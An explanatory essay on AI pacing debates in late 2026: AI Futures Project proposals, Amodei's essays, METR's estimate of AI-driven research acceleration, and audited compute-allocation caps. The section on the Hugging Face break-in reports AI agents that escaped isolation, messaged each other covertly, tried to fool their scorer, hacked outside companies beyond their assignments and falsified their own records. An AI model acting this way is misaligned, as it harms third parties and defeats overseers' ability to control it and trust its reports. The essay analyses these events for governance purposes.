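# The AI Futures Project's response to Dario Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"

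## What the post is, who wrote it and the ideas it assumes

Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* is a blog post of 1 December 2026 that answers an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a small American nonprofit that forecasts the course of artificial intelligence. Amodei's essay, published a day earlier, called for laws to slow AI development and described steps that Anthropic was taking by itself. Lifland's subtitle is "A step in the right direction, but not far enough". He supports most of the rules Amodei proposed: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. But he thinks the resulting delays are too short. Amodei would also block models that reach certain capability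 levels without matching progress on safety. Lifland prefers a compute cap, which limits the share of a company's computing power that goes to making future models more capable. He also wants a pause as soon as possible, which Amodei rejects outright. During the pause, the United States would try to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has a staff of seven and gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He quit because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly once AI approached human-level general ability. The two research leads are Thomas Larsen and Lifland. Larsen previously founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Lifland specialises in forecasting AI capabilities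 and ranks second on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting competition.

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander published in April 2025. It follows AI from systems that outdo human programmers to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In one ending the companies race ahead and lose control, and in the other they slow down. Lifland was still explaining and revising its claims more than a year later in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The group has had a link to Anthropic through Jonas Vollmer, whose venture firm had invested early in the company. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, listed Vollmer among the team, but he is not on the current staff list.

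Most of the group's later work is forecasting, and the delay estimates in the December post come from its AI Futures Model, which simulates how quickly AI progresses as it takes over more of the research. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe one way to set this model. They estimate how much faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies, subtract one (so that no speed-up counts as zero), and work out how often the result doubles. They then extend that trend to the point where a company would rather fire its human engineers than stop using AI for coding. Two further milestones that matter for the December post are a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which fully automates AI research and development, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which can automate nearly all white-collar work.

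In November 2026 the group abruptly shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a SAR in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and give TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. They estimate from new evidence from Anthropic that AI was already making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive settings had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up that large. They acknowledge that their model failed to predict this, and offer possible explanations without settling on one. The model still has some use for comparing policies, but the failure is a reason to treat its figures loosely.

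Other forecasters who take the subject seriously expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) recorded Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil discussing the chance that runaway progress produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent. Both thought either probability was high enough to require a plan.

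### Amodei and Anthropic

Amodei began as a biologist, moved into AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016. He later helped found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's founding idea as a "Race to the Top", in which a developer that builds carefully and still succeeds will push its competitors to copy its safety practices, because recruits and customers ask for them. He concedes that this pressure is strongest when Anthropic leads, but that a leading Anthropic also speeds up the whole field.

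Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before the essay was published. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, reported that the shares were offered at $83 and opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion.

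Critics had raised the commercial motive before the listing. Dave Karpf (2026), responding to an earlier essay by Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was asking everyone to slow down while running the company in the lead and preparing to sell its shares to the public. He also asked whether the industry should police itself at all. The concern about motive has some merit, because a slowdown that binds every company tends to preserve their current ranking, which benefits the leader. But Anthropic's decision to postpone its own next training run by at least six weeks binds no other company, and Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but adds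 that it doesn't always do so.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent, to $106.45, on the day of the essay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). We can't infer Amodei's motive from one day's trading, but the rise makes it harder to argue that the announcement hurt the company with investors. His motive is also a separate question from whether the proposed rules would work.

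### How a company makes a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Building one starts with pretraining, the longest single computation in the process. The company feeds an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. The network predicts the next small piece of text, and a program measures the error and adjusts the values slightly to reduce it. After enough repetitions, the network has learned a great deal about language, facts and reasoning, but it is not yet very useful as an assistant.

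In later training, engineers train the network on examples of good answers, then let it attempt tasks that a program or another model can grade, such as fixing a bug in code. Each round strengthens whatever led to high scores. Much of the computing power at this stage goes into generating the attempts.

Alongside these two stages, researchers constantly test new algorithms, data mixtures and kinds of practice task on smaller models, and use what works in the next big run. Their findings can matter as much as additional chips, because a method that reaches the same ability with half the computation in effect doubles the company's hardware for that purpose.

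Once a model is finished, the company sells access to it and also uses it internally. Copies of the model write code, launch experiments, prepare data and analyse the results. This AI labour also uses computing power, since every working copy occupies chips. Running a finished model, as opposed to training one, is called inference.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use invented numbers to illustrate how a company might divide its computing power. Capabilities research takes 64 percent, by which they mean experiments, data generation, training and the internal inference that supports them. Serving customers takes 19 percent, and another 2 percent serves customers in a way that feeds back into training. The rest consists of safeguards against misuse (4 percent), other research (4 percent) and idle machines (7 percent). The example illustrates why the group looks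 at computing power first, because nearly everything that makes the next model better draws on the same pool.

It also matters where the extra chips for safety research come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a company that gives safety research more chips. New capabilities arrive on the same dates as before if the company takes the chips from serving customers, but they arrive later if it takes the chips from capabilities research, which gives safety research longer to catch up.

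### How better models speed up work on the next ones

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means using AI models to build better AI models. Amodei treats it as a spectrum. The mild end includes things AI companies have done for years, such as having a model write code that filters data. The far end, which he calls "full RSI", is a model building its successor, which then builds its own successor, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

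Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, the added labour increases the total research effort, and that effort produces a more capable model. For him the key question is whether this loop is strong enough to accelerate even if the stock of chips stays fixed. Better models speed up the loop by adding labour, but improvements also tend to get harder to find, which slows it down.

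A simple model shows when AI doing AI research would make progress accelerate. Let *S* be all the research effort so far, and suppose capability is proportional to *S*^*r*. If AI does the research, the effort added each month is proportional to capability, so *S* grows by an amount proportional to *S*^*r* and its percentage growth is proportional to *S*^(*r*−1). If *r* is above 1, that percentage rises as research accumulates, and progress accelerates. If *r* is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, the percentage falls over time, even though the AI is still improving itself. The real process is more complicated. In particular, extra researchers, human or AI, still have to wait for chips to run their experiments, so doubling the labour does not double the pace.

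METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some direct evidence about the loop. METR, a nonprofit evaluator with access to the company's internal data and staff, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Davidson takes the report as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

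The loop explains why delaying a training run differs from delaying the use of a finished model. Suppose a company uses model A and plans to start pretraining model B in November. If it delays the run until January, its researchers keep looking for improvements with A's help and can use the spare chips for experiments. Model B then starts from a better training recipe, which makes up for some of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the accumulated improvements a "software overhang". He worries that they could cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes, or that China could steal them in the meantime.

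Suppose instead that the company trains B on schedule but must wait some weeks before using it for capabilities research. Until then, it has to work towards model C with A, the weaker assistant, and it faces the same wait when C is ready. This delay slows the research itself. Lifland therefore expects Anthropic's six-week postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by days, and he expects a 14-day waiting period to delay them by weeks if the company kept to it throughout the automation of AI research. The comparison is a little uneven because the postponement happens once, while the waiting period applies to every new model.

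### The fear behind pacing, and how pacing differs from a pause

The group's greatest fear is that people will lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Alignment means making an AI's aims and behaviour match what people intend, and Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align a SAR. If such a system took over AI research with the wrong aims, it could sabotage safety work or shape its successors to share those aims. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* lists some thresholds that might show people had lost control. An early one is that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, and a late one is the death of more than a billion people. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies expressed a version of this worry, warning of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability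 to understand or control the resulting systems".

The remedy is generally called pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast AI systems become more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September for slowing capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up, and said that progress would still seem fast. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) sharply distinguishes pacing from a pause, in which development stops and later restarts, he expects from a worse position. Pacing instead involves choosing a speed and adjusting it depending on how well institutions cope. He also complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice.

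Unlike Amodei, the AI Futures Project counts a temporary pause as a form of pacing, and it considers a pause the simplest form to enforce. This is why Lifland can ask for a pause in the name of pacing, while Amodei calls for pacing but describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". To impose a pause, a government could, for instance, require companies to spend all their computing power on serving outside customers. Companies would keep selling existing models but stop frontier training, although they might stockpile training data beforehand, and human engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The group described this as a stopgap until rules were ready to let training resume at a controlled speed.

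## July to early November 2026: the call to slow AI development takes shape

In 2023, campaigners were already asking AI companies to pause. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. By mid-September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown, and the heads of two rival companies had welcomed his plan.

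### The open letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), 1,134 staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller firms had signed it by the end of the first day. Amodei was among the signatories. Five days later, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the count at 1,324 and noted the signatures of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence.

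The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories wanted to start early because some companies may be close to fully automating AI research, according to the Center for AI Safety's account of the letter in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, argued that without this groundwork governments would either fail to coordinate or have to do so by much worse means.

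OpenAI backed the letter as a company, in similarly conditional terms. It expected that AI might one day speed up frontier development so much that the world would need to pace it, and it offered to help with work led by the US government. Because the letter was conditional, people could sign it whether they wanted a slowdown that autumn or doubted that one would ever be needed. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people inside the companies were concerned, but weak evidence that they supported any particular rule.

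The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, turned the condition into a policy proposal. It warned against slowing AI lightly, because faster growth and new medicines would be valuable. It proposed working out in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and setting thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move chips and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building applications. Such a policy does little harm if the danger never arrives. But it relies on somebody noticing in time that a company has crossed a threshold, which proved difficult at Anthropic that same summer.

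### The break-in at Hugging Face

A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against new capabilities. This was a notable change for Altman, whom Axios called a leading proponent of acceleration.

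The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a small piece of data as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another through a shared system for installing software, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated.

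Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board. Within hours they worked out how to produce the required data without doing the task. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject such answers, so they began collective projects to fool it. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. About 700 eventually joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it fell outside their assignments. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

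METR acknowledges weaknesses in this work. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they say these agents are often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI released its own findings on the same day, but METR did not check those. The counts are best read as approximate, but the main finding doesn't depend on them, since the transcripts and the message board show the agents organising the attack in their own words.

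It is less certain how much we can infer from the incident about more capable systems. The agents were trying to pass a test, so the incident is stronger evidence that a leading company could not contain its agents than that the agents had long-term aims of their own. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, said that in her personal view it was "a major warning shot" and might be the last.

### AI Futures' proposals for the United States

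The AI Futures Project answered the open letter on 5 August, after brainstorming for what it called the better part of a week. It defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AIs above a specified capability level, so a rule has to be judged by how far it postpones dangerous capabilities. The group listed four options, from the simplest to the most demanding, and would mostly introduce them in that order.

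The temporary pause comes first, though the group would skip it if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

Under the second option, companies could train again, but with little computing power. They would have to use at least a set share of their computing power, for example 70 percent, to run models for outside customers, and at least another share, for example 25 percent, for safety research. A company that met both minimums exactly would have 5 percent left for everything else, including capabilities research. In a hypothetical example that Dean and Larsen later used, capabilities research took 64 percent. The cut in computing power for capabilities research would be severe, though progress would fall proportionally less, because researchers could still have good ideas and would choose their experiments more carefully.

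Companies could cheat by labeling capabilities research as safety research, and outsiders often can't tell the two apart. The group would therefore require companies to publish all the code and results produced with the safety share, with limited exceptions. Auditors working inside the companies would enforce publication but would not have to decide which research counted as safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvement to its competitors. The government would measure how capable the models were becoming, partly with private tests that companies could not train for, and would adjust the minimum shares if progress was too fast or too slow.

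The third option, an alternative to the second, limits which models may help with AI research. The group's best guess was that companies should wait perhaps nine months after they finish training a model before using it for this research. Besides slowing research, the rule would delay the point at which a model might be able to sabotage the research or train its successor to share its aims. Unlike the second option, it regulates AI labour directly and doesn't limit how many chips companies use.

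The last option is to limit risk itself, with independent assessors estimating the risk from each company. The authors thought this was probably the ideal system. It would reward companies for agreeing to use safer methods, even ones that were ten times less efficient, and would let them advance whenever they had a strong safety case. The authors' example was a limit of 1 percent existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 percent (1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.11). The figure was only an illustration, but it suggests how much danger the authors thought companies might already be creating. They also recognized that the risk estimates would be subjective, which makes this option the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

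*AI 2040: Plan A*, the group's earlier scenario, put an international agreement before serious domestic regulation. The group now thought that starting with domestic regulation might be better, though it wanted international rules to replace domestic ones as early as possible. Chinese companies learn partly by distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, and they might also steal models and methods. If American companies slowed down, the models and methods available to copy or steal would be less advanced, so China would slow down too. The size of this effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. The argument over China's position continued into December.

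It also claimed that the government could impose pacing immediately, with essentially no further preparation. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no existing statute explicitly mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps, so an administration would probably have to stretch either the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 that the first does not authorise peacetime tariffs, and nobody has ever used either law to pace a technology. The objection does not refute the practical claim, since counting chips may well require little preparation. But if Congress has to pass a new law first, the claim that pacing could start immediately is too optimistic.

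The authors subtitled the post "Tentative proposals" and said that none of its ideas was as polished as their earlier scenario. They hoped that in a few months they would have something they could firmly endorse. In November, two of them proposed a compute cap.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he believed that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. It had done little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm with greater capabilities and no worse aims could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said that Anthropic had had similar but milder incidents, and that every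 frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

The two reasons support each other. Slow progress would give companies time to study the failure and fix it before much stronger agents arrived, and fast progress would be less alarming if agents were reliable. Amodei's answer to his own objection from 2023 also depends partly on the incident. Models can now deceive, cheat and attack, so researchers have real failures to study. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent that time on alignment.

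His plan had three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with an employee's access. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training processes as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other companies.
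2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expected some of this to be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, alongside export controls. He warned that it would be hard to verify whether each side was complying.

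Amodei's three steps were much less specific than the August proposals from AI Futures. They included no required division of computing power and no waiting period, and he said that pacing did not mean halting training. He put verification first, reasoning that nobody can rely on a promise to slow down unless outsiders can check it.

Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, both responded favourably. The first step was the only binding one, and it applied only to Anthropic.

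Karpf objected to the industry designing its own supervision, though not to the three steps in principle. He concentrated on the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thought that evaluators who depended on a company's goodwill would end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain Enron. He added that pay would make this worse, because Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth as much would sooner or later apply for one. He also quoted the writer SE Gyges, who argued that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had there.

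I think Karpf is right about voluntary evaluators and somewhat unfair about the plan.

Amodei asked governments to require other companies to have evaluators, and he expected the second step to need government support, so his proposal went beyond industry self-regulation. But until a law passed, the evaluators at Anthropic would have only the powers that Anthropic gave them. METR's work there that autumn was an early test of how much this limit mattered.

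### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

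The public part of the estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's models climbed this scale 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. To explain that difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

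After weighing this together with the confidential evidence, METR estimated a rate about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observed that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump followed by progress at the old speed, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

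METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI was not yet making major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". Most of the speed-up so far therefore seems to have come from AI helping people.

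In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked out how large that help would have to be. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more training compute, which contributes *c*, and from better methods, which contribute *s*, so the old rate is *c* + *s*. If the rate doubles while *c* stays the same, methods have to contribute 2*s* + *c*, which is 2 + *c*/*s* times as much as before. This multiple is 2.5 if compute used to contribute half as much as methods, and 3 if the two contributed equally. Cotra estimates that it is about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

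Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. With the same chips, discovering things two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times the labour. She raises this to about ten times, because several months of rapid progress have used up the easier discoveries. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement doesn't prove much, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and Cotra's estimate depends on her assumptions. If labour mattered more than experiments, for example, less of it would be needed.

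The estimate also bore directly on Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at which the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the report, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible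 that those models had already crossed the threshold. The uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3, which makes a threshold of exactly two hard to apply.

The finding has two larger limits. First, it concerns well-specified tasks, where a program can check the answer, and METR was unsure how closely these track usefulness in messier work. Models were also increasingly scoring near the top of Anthropic's benchmarks. Second, Anthropic's redactions prevent the public from examining most of the case. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and list the kinds, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

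This record partly supports Karpf. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it future access, and one member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR took no payment and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold, which a captured evaluator would have had reason to avoid. The limits of METR's authority were clearest when Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

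## November 2026: capping computing power or delaying the use of new models

The AI Futures Project wants every frontier company to publish regularly how it divides its computing power and to let an outside auditor verify the figures. METR could not establish how Anthropic divides its computing power in the assessment it published on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland proposed the audited reports, called Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCADs), as the first step towards slowing down. A week after that, Dean and Larsen worked out how a company could produce one. They would then use the disclosures to limit capabilities research to a small share of the company's computing power. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of very rapid progress that begins once AI does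 most of the work of improving AI.

### Why verification comes first

Lifland begins with how a company could break a rule. It could do the forbidden work on chips the auditors don't know about, or misdescribe what the known chips are doing. So auditors would have to check the company's account of the known chips and make sure there are no others.

They would have to do this even under a rule that isn't about chips. If a law forbade a company to use its newest model for AI research, auditors would need to check that none of the company's machines were running the model for that purpose, which means telling the company's own use apart from its customers' use. They would also need to rule out that a customer was doing the research and passing back the results, or that the company was using a competitor's newer model instead. Rules about safety methods have the same weakness, because a company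 could promise that its models will always reason in readable text, then keep the promise only on the machines that auditors inspect.

More generally, Dean and Larsen argue that any policy that slows AI development must either reduce its inputs, such as chips or labour, or make companies use them less efficiently. Either way, a company gains by secretly ignoring the policy on some of its machines.

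This argument is convincing about hidden chips, but less so about the need to classify every piece of work. If a law banned all use of a new model for ninety days, auditors would have to find any running copies but would not have to judge what the copies were doing. They would have to judge that if the law let the company test the model for safety or sell it to customers. A sensible law would surely allow safety testing, so some classification is hard to avoid in practice.

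Lifland considers publication desirable but less essential than the audit. Its main benefit is that a company could prove to its competitors that it had slowed down, and some of them might follow. Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on similar pressure, but here the competitors would have audited figures.

### Counting the computing power

Dean and Larsen would have each company keep a database with an entry for every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the number of GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour), the type of chip and the time. The other details depend on the kind of work. For a research job, the company records who owns it and which code and datasets it uses. For customer use of a model, it records the account, the model, the amount of text and whether any of the exchange is used in training. It records much the same for its own staff's use of finished models. For a monitoring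 program, it records which jobs the program checks.

Each research job's entry also links to the AI agent that started the job and to any other jobs and agents the job started. AI agents now launch many jobs themselves, so these links let an auditor trace all the computing power used back to the original task, even when a coding agent starts an experiment that starts twenty more agents.

The log's one deliberate gap is the text of exchanges with customers whose agreements say the company does not keep it. For these customers, auditors would see the account, the model and the volume of text, but not what the model was doing.

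Next, the company adds up the hours. Because an hour on a new chip may accomplish several times as much as an hour on an old one, Dean and Larsen would convert all of them into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of hours on an H100, an older Nvidia chip. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. Suppose a company uses 100 new chips for capabilities research and 300 old ones to serve customers. If each new chip counts as three old ones, capabilities research takes 300 of 600 units, or 50 percent. If each counts as two, it takes 200 of 500, or 40 percent. A company under a cap would therefore have an incentive to choose a low rate for the chips its researchers use, so Dean and Larsen would have it publish its rates along with the totals.

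AI classifiers and human staff then sort the jobs. Work counts as capabilities research if it makes models more capable at all, even if it also makes them safer. The company also estimates how much of its computing power is idle, including spare machines, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use.

The result is a short breakdown like the two below. Dean and Larsen invented both examples, and the second column shows the allocation after a company has shifted computing power away from capabilities research.

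| Use of computing power | Without a slowdown | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers in ways that feed into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The total for capabilities, which includes customer work that feeds into training, falls from 66 to 20 percent. Most of the difference goes to customers, so the company would more than double the computing power that brings in revenue. This makes the proposal easier to accept than an order to switch machines off. The company could still lose revenue if customers wanted a better model more than greater use of the existing one.

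### Disclosure and audit

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing a breakdown every two weeks. Each would cover the method, the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capabilities research. A project's chance of selection would be proportional to the computing power it used.

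A sample of 30 is likely to reveal large-scale mislabelling but can easily miss small amounts. If a tenth of the supposedly harmless computing power went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appeared in the sample would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. At 2 percent, the chance would be only 45 percent, although repeated samples would raise it over time. Readers would also have to recognise that the project was mislabelled from the company's own description.

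The penalty for a false report depends on where the company publishes it. Dean and Larsen would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They would then move the report as soon as possible to a document that carries more serious liability, such as the company's financial disclosures. They expect this to improve internal checks too, because a chief executive who could be liable for a false figure has a strong reason to verify it. Liability would not prevent deliberate deception by executives, or by staff who hid their work from executives.

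Finally, an independent auditor verifies the report. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They worry especially about capabilities research that a company does on outside computers or mislabels, which can distort the figures without an outright lie. They would have companies state explicitly that they are doing neither. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to evade the rules.

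An error of that size would limit how strict a cap could usefully be. Suppose the 6 percent refers to all the company's computing power, and the company hides as much capabilities research as it can. A 15 percent cap would then work like a 21 percent cap, which is still far below 64 percent. A 5 percent cap, which is what the group's August example amounted to, would work like an 11 percent cap and allow more than twice the intended amount of capabilities research. The 6 percent estimate is also untested, because no frontier company has yet run such an audit while under pressure to cheat. Dean and Larsen say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

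### How much a 15 percent cap would slow progress

A formula that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed gives a rough idea of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses it to describe how fast a company finds better methods:

speed of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI. The formula has the same form as Cotra's, which gave the two inputs equal weight. With an exponent below 1, halving one input reduces the speed by less than half.

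If a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 15 percent of its computing power, while its labour and total computing power stay the same, the research slows to (15/64)^0.45, or about 52 percent of its earlier speed. The speed falls by only about half, even though the research loses more than three quarters of its computing power. If the company secretly used another 6 percent of its computing power for capabilities research, the speed would be about 61 percent of what it was before the cut.

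This is only an illustration, and AI Futures uses a different, more elaborate model. The illustration holds labour constant, but AI labour runs on chips, so the cap would limit it too. If all labour were AI and shrank in proportion to the chips, speed would fall to 15/64, or 23 percent. Human researchers don't run on chips, so the figure for software progress should lie between the two figures, and move closer to 23 percent as AI takes over more of the work. The cap would also shrink the final training runs, an effect the formula leaves out.

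A fixed percentage cap allows more capabilities computing as a company's stock of chips grows. In a scenario that Gan analyses, a company's total computing power doubles every six months. A company that cut its capabilities share from 64 to 15 percent would return to its original amount of capabilities computing, within the cap, after about twelve and a half months. Without the cap, it would have more than four times as much by then, so the cap would still be slowing it down. But to keep the amount of capabilities computing constant, a government would have to halve the permitted percentage every six months.

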